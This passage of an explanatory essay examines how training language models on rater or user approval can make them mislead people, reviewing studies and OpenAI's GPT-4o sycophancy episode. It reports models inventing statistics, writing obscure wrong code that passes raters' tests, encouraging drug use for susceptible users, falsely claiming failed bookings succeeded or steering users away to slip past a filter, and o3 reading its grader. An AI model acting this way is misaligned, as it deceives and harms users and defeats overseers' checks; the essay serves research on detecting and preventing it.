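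But a minority can also be wrong. If one group of raters believes that vaccines cause autism, taking the minimum score would suppress a true answer that the other four groups approve of. The five scores could be the same as in the sugar example, so the developer has to know which group to trust on which subject.

Using separate groups of raters makes targeting harder, because a falsehood scores well under the ensemble's minimum only if it convinces every group, but some falsehoods will. Cotra similarly argues that replacing the raters with more thoughtful ones would shift the model's incentive to manipulating the new raters in ways they don't notice.

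Christiano and colleagues take a similar view of adding cameras to the vault or asking people to watch more closely. They think using many independent sensors is a sensible precaution but could fail against a sophisticated enough system. They would also rather not depend on adding sensors faster than an AI can find ways to fool them.

An easier change is to stop people from rating answers to their own questions. Someone who asks a question based on a misconception may well prefer an answer that confirms it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that independent raters would produce less sycophantic policies, but they have not tested this. Independent raters would help little in the sugar example, because many of them hold the same belief as the person asking.

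### Stopping before the policy models its raters

Even if early stopping cannot detect rater error, it might end training before the policy learns to model its raters. The results from o3 give this idea some support. At an earlier checkpoint, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 40% of the time, against 24% for the other copy, a gap of 16 percentage points. At the later checkpoint, the gap was 78 points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership also rose on average during the run. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership or against fictional EU laws.

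However, both the earlier and later checkpoints sometimes searched for or read the grader, in up to a third of samples on some tests. Some of the ability to target raters' beliefs may also come from pretraining, since learning to predict human writing teaches a model a good deal about what people believe. Cotra adds that raters' feedback also contains information about what they look for and what they fail to understand.

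A developer would also need a different signal for when to stop. The usual signal is a fall in approval, but a policy that gets better at predicting its raters' beliefs will raise their approval. Højmark and colleagues' test could be used instead, although it requires fine-tuning two copies of every checkpoint and covers only the kinds of task it includes. Stopping when the test first shows a gap would also mean losing any useful skills the policy would have learned in the rest of the run.

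Some people have suggested to Cotra that training might favour honesty anyway, because doing what people intended is a simple and natural strategy. Cotra doubts this and thinks it risky to assume that training will be powerful enough to produce a transformative model yet will keep favouring honesty even when deceit earns more reward. Neither side has proved its case, but the case for honesty is stronger when deceit earns only slightly more reward, or when training ends before the difference has much effect.

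Even if the policy were prevented from targeting raters' beliefs, blind selection would still pick out errors, and these can become common very early in optimization. In the sugar example, false answers make up half of all answers at 0.83 nats. To keep them below 10%, the developer would have to stop at 0.02 nats, when the average score had risen by only 0.05, out of an eventual rise of 0.84.

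## What have experiments shown about models trained to win raters' approval?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to win raters' approval misleads real people. It measured how often raters approved of the model's answers and how often the answers were correct, before and after training.

### Raters with three minutes to decide

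In one task, the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other task, a DeepSeek model of similar size wrote Python programs. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

The researchers trained with PPO on three rewards, none of which measured correctness directly. For the passages, one reward model learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per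 program. The two-test reward matched raters' verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as raters matched each other (0.63).

After the model was trained, 35 people judged its answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct judgements, and none of them knew which version of the model had produced an answer. Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness barely changed.

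| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance on these questions. They had not become careless, since those judging passages used the full three minutes for both the original and the trained model, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

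Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and some included invented statistics that raters found authoritative. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. For one problem, a rater spotted the mistake in the original model's clearly organized program, which passed 58.1% of the full set of tests. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but the rater could not follow it and instead wrote three tests, all of which passed.

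Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters' approval of wrong answers increased much less than with the flawed rewards, which suggests that those rewards, rather than PPO itself, made the models misleading.

The paper does not give a KL weight. Its PPO training followed common RLHF practice, which includes a KL penalty, so it probably used one. If so, the penalty did not prevent the result, but the experiment cannot show whether a larger weight would have.

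Blind selection is enough to explain these findings. Even if the policy has no representation of a rater, a program that passes the two easiest tests will probably pass a rater's simple tests too. The researchers suggest that the policy may have learned to predict raters' tests. To test this, one could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method and fine-tune two copies of the policy on documents about raters who check different things. If the policy targets raters' beliefs, the two copies should write programs that fail in different places.

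The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Similar probes had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The probe did little better than chance on the new policies. That could be because the policies had no representation of misleading anyone, or because the probe didn't carry over to a different model.

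### How much depended on missing information?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original paper's code and found that the policy had received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. The policy therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it. When Chandna et al. reran the training, the policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

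A replication with the general reward model reproduced the original pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. A second experiment used a Llama 3.1 model instead, gave the policy and the reward model the full passages, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a change from about 52% to about 50% in the original setup.

Chandna and colleagues blame the missing passages for the original result, but the older model or its prompts must also have contributed to the fall in accuracy. When they shortened the passages again while keeping the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may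 have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because this is a realistic feature of human evaluation, but their paper does not mention the limit. If their run on true correctness used the same shortened passages, the policy still had some room to improve, and the flawed rewards did not produce that improvement.

Given this criticism, the study is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading, but better evidence about a narrower case in which the policy cannot determine the correct answer and the reward cannot distinguish it from wrong ones. In that case, training produced arguments that led people to accept wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often, even though they had the passage. In the corrected experiment, the reward model could compare the argument with its source, and training for approval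 improved accuracy. The danger in practice depends on how many questions resemble the narrower case.

### Simulated users who are easily led

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a policy trained on chatbot users' ratings would treat susceptible users differently. Chatbot users rate answers to their own questions, so the conversation gives the policy a good deal of information about them. A policy has little information about paid raters, who usually judge answers to other people's questions.

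Language models simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the policy on them with KTO, a method related to DPO that doesn't need pairs of answers.

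| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Replies that did not mention a failed booking | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A choice that felt good at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

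When all users gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed this behaviour.

The researchers then mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Notes at the start of each conversation described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Only the gullible or dependent users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

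After a training run in which 10% of users were susceptible, the researchers tested the policy on a message from a man tempted to take methamphetamine to get through his shifts. The policy urged him to take it when the notes about him described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but helped him look for other ways to manage stress when they described him as open to them.

Another result shows that blind selection can produce this selective behaviour, even though it looks like targeting. In this version of the experiment, half the users were susceptible, and the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes described users as gullible. Liking red does not explain why someone would approve of bad advice, so training had attached the behaviour to an arbitrary cue.

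In another version, the opening messages were the same for both groups, so the policy could tell the groups apart only by how users responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the other users.

The model's written reasoning offers some evidence of targeting. In the case of the man tempted by methamphetamine, it wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". More often, its reasoning justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues obtained this reasoning with a prompt that repeatedly asked the model for its motives, and they warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

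A stronger test would introduce users with a weakness that never appeared in training and is described only in words. A policy could adapt its advice to these users if it predicted what people will believe, but not if it had only learned to react to certain cues.

The experiment also shows why early stopping can fail. The researchers assumed that a developer would measure user satisfaction and stop training at its peak, so they evaluated the version of the policy with the highest user ratings. That version was harmful because harmful replies earned those ratings. KTO's counterpart to the KL weight was 0.1 in most runs, and the study does not report the effect of changing it. As in the sugar example, average KL divergence would be a poor way to detect the problem if the policy changed its behaviour with only 2% of users.

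### Safeguards that backfired

Mixing standard safety data into the training did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the examples. It improved the policy's scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the policy look safer than it was. Even without the safety data, these benchmarks often failed to detect the effects of training on exploitable feedback. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy scored the same as the original model.

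Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none was consistently best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

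In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The policy instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice. GPT-4o mini often missed this, although its input included the failed bookings and instructions to treat hidden errors as deception.

Filtering works somewhat like an ensemble that takes the minimum score, because a conversation needs the approval of both the user and the judge. It fails in the same way when both approve a bad reply. Selection alone could produce the new tactic, without any plan to evade the judge, because training could reinforce only the conversations that the judge did not filter out.

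The users were simulated, and their situations were partly unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and harmful choices led to good experiences in the short term. The study shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how often real users give it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

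The GPT-4o update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, announced changes to training and to the model's standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy.

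A made-up example shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below an honest one on the primary reward and 3 points above it on user feedback. If training uses a weighted average of the two, the flattering answer scores higher overall when user feedback has more than 25% of the weight. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

Before the launch, the model did well in most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas including mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured it. The company chose to trust the positive results over the testers'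 unease.

The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block releases over behavioural problems even if user trials looked good.

The user trial failed for the same reason that approval fails as a signal for early stopping. Users liked the answers, so the results supported launching. OpenAI's account does not mention a KL penalty, an ensemble of reward models or a stopping rule, so the episode is not evidence of whether stronger versions of these defences would have helped.

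Blind selection again fits the account, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers and the new reward reinforced them. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could have helped the model target individual users. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Changing the user's beliefs stored in memory while keeping the question fixed would show whether the model adapts to those beliefs. The experiment with favourite colours suggests that this test would not show whether the model predicts what the user will believe.

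### Tests that vary the defences

The most direct test of a KL penalty comes from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), which trained models using a lie detector that missed some deceptive answers. When the detector caught about 70% of deceptive answers, weakening the penalty in GRPO increased deception. With the penalty's weight, β, below 0.05, roughly 90% of answers were deceptive and undetected, while at larger values deception fell towards zero. When the detector caught about 90% of deceptive answers, the penalty mattered much less. In DPO, changing β made no significant difference.

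The GRPO result fits the formula for the penalized optimum if the reference policy rarely deceives, so it is not evidence that a penalty would help against common misconceptions. The result could occur without the policy targeting the detector, because training on the detector's mistakes would reinforce undetected lies even if the policy had no representation of the detector.

There is evidence on how optimization affects sycophancy, but less on the defences. Besides the best-of-n tests described earlier, Shapira and colleagues compared a Llama 3 model before and after PPO training and found that it agreed with users' mistakes more often afterwards. They did not vary the KL weight in this comparison. In their measurements of reward-model bias, they used different instructions to generate agreeing and correcting answers, so some of the difference in scores may reflect style instead of agreement.

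Shapira and colleagues also derived a more targeted correction, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. For a single prompt, the smallest amount that stops training from making such answers more common is

β × log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if this is negative, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(score/β) for agreeing and correcting answers, as before. In the sugar example, this gives 0.2 × log(148.4/1) = 1 point, exactly the advantage that raters gave the false answer. Its share would then stay at 5%.

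Shapira and colleagues did not test this correction, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The correction requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a policy trained against such a detector may exploit its mistakes.

No published experiment appears to vary the number of reward models and measure whether people believe more false answers. The closest evidence is that three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, favoured agreement on similar shares of Shapira and colleagues' prompts. The paper does not report whether all three went wrong on the same prompts, which would largely determine how much an ensemble could help.

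There is also little direct evidence on when to stop training. Williams and colleagues tracked harmful behaviour through training and found that it grew along with user ratings, so stopping earlier would have reduced it. But they did not test a stopping rule based on anything other than those ratings. A useful experiment would have people with more time or knowledge than ordinary raters check answers from several stages of training, and would compare when accuracy peaks with when ordinary raters' approval peaks.
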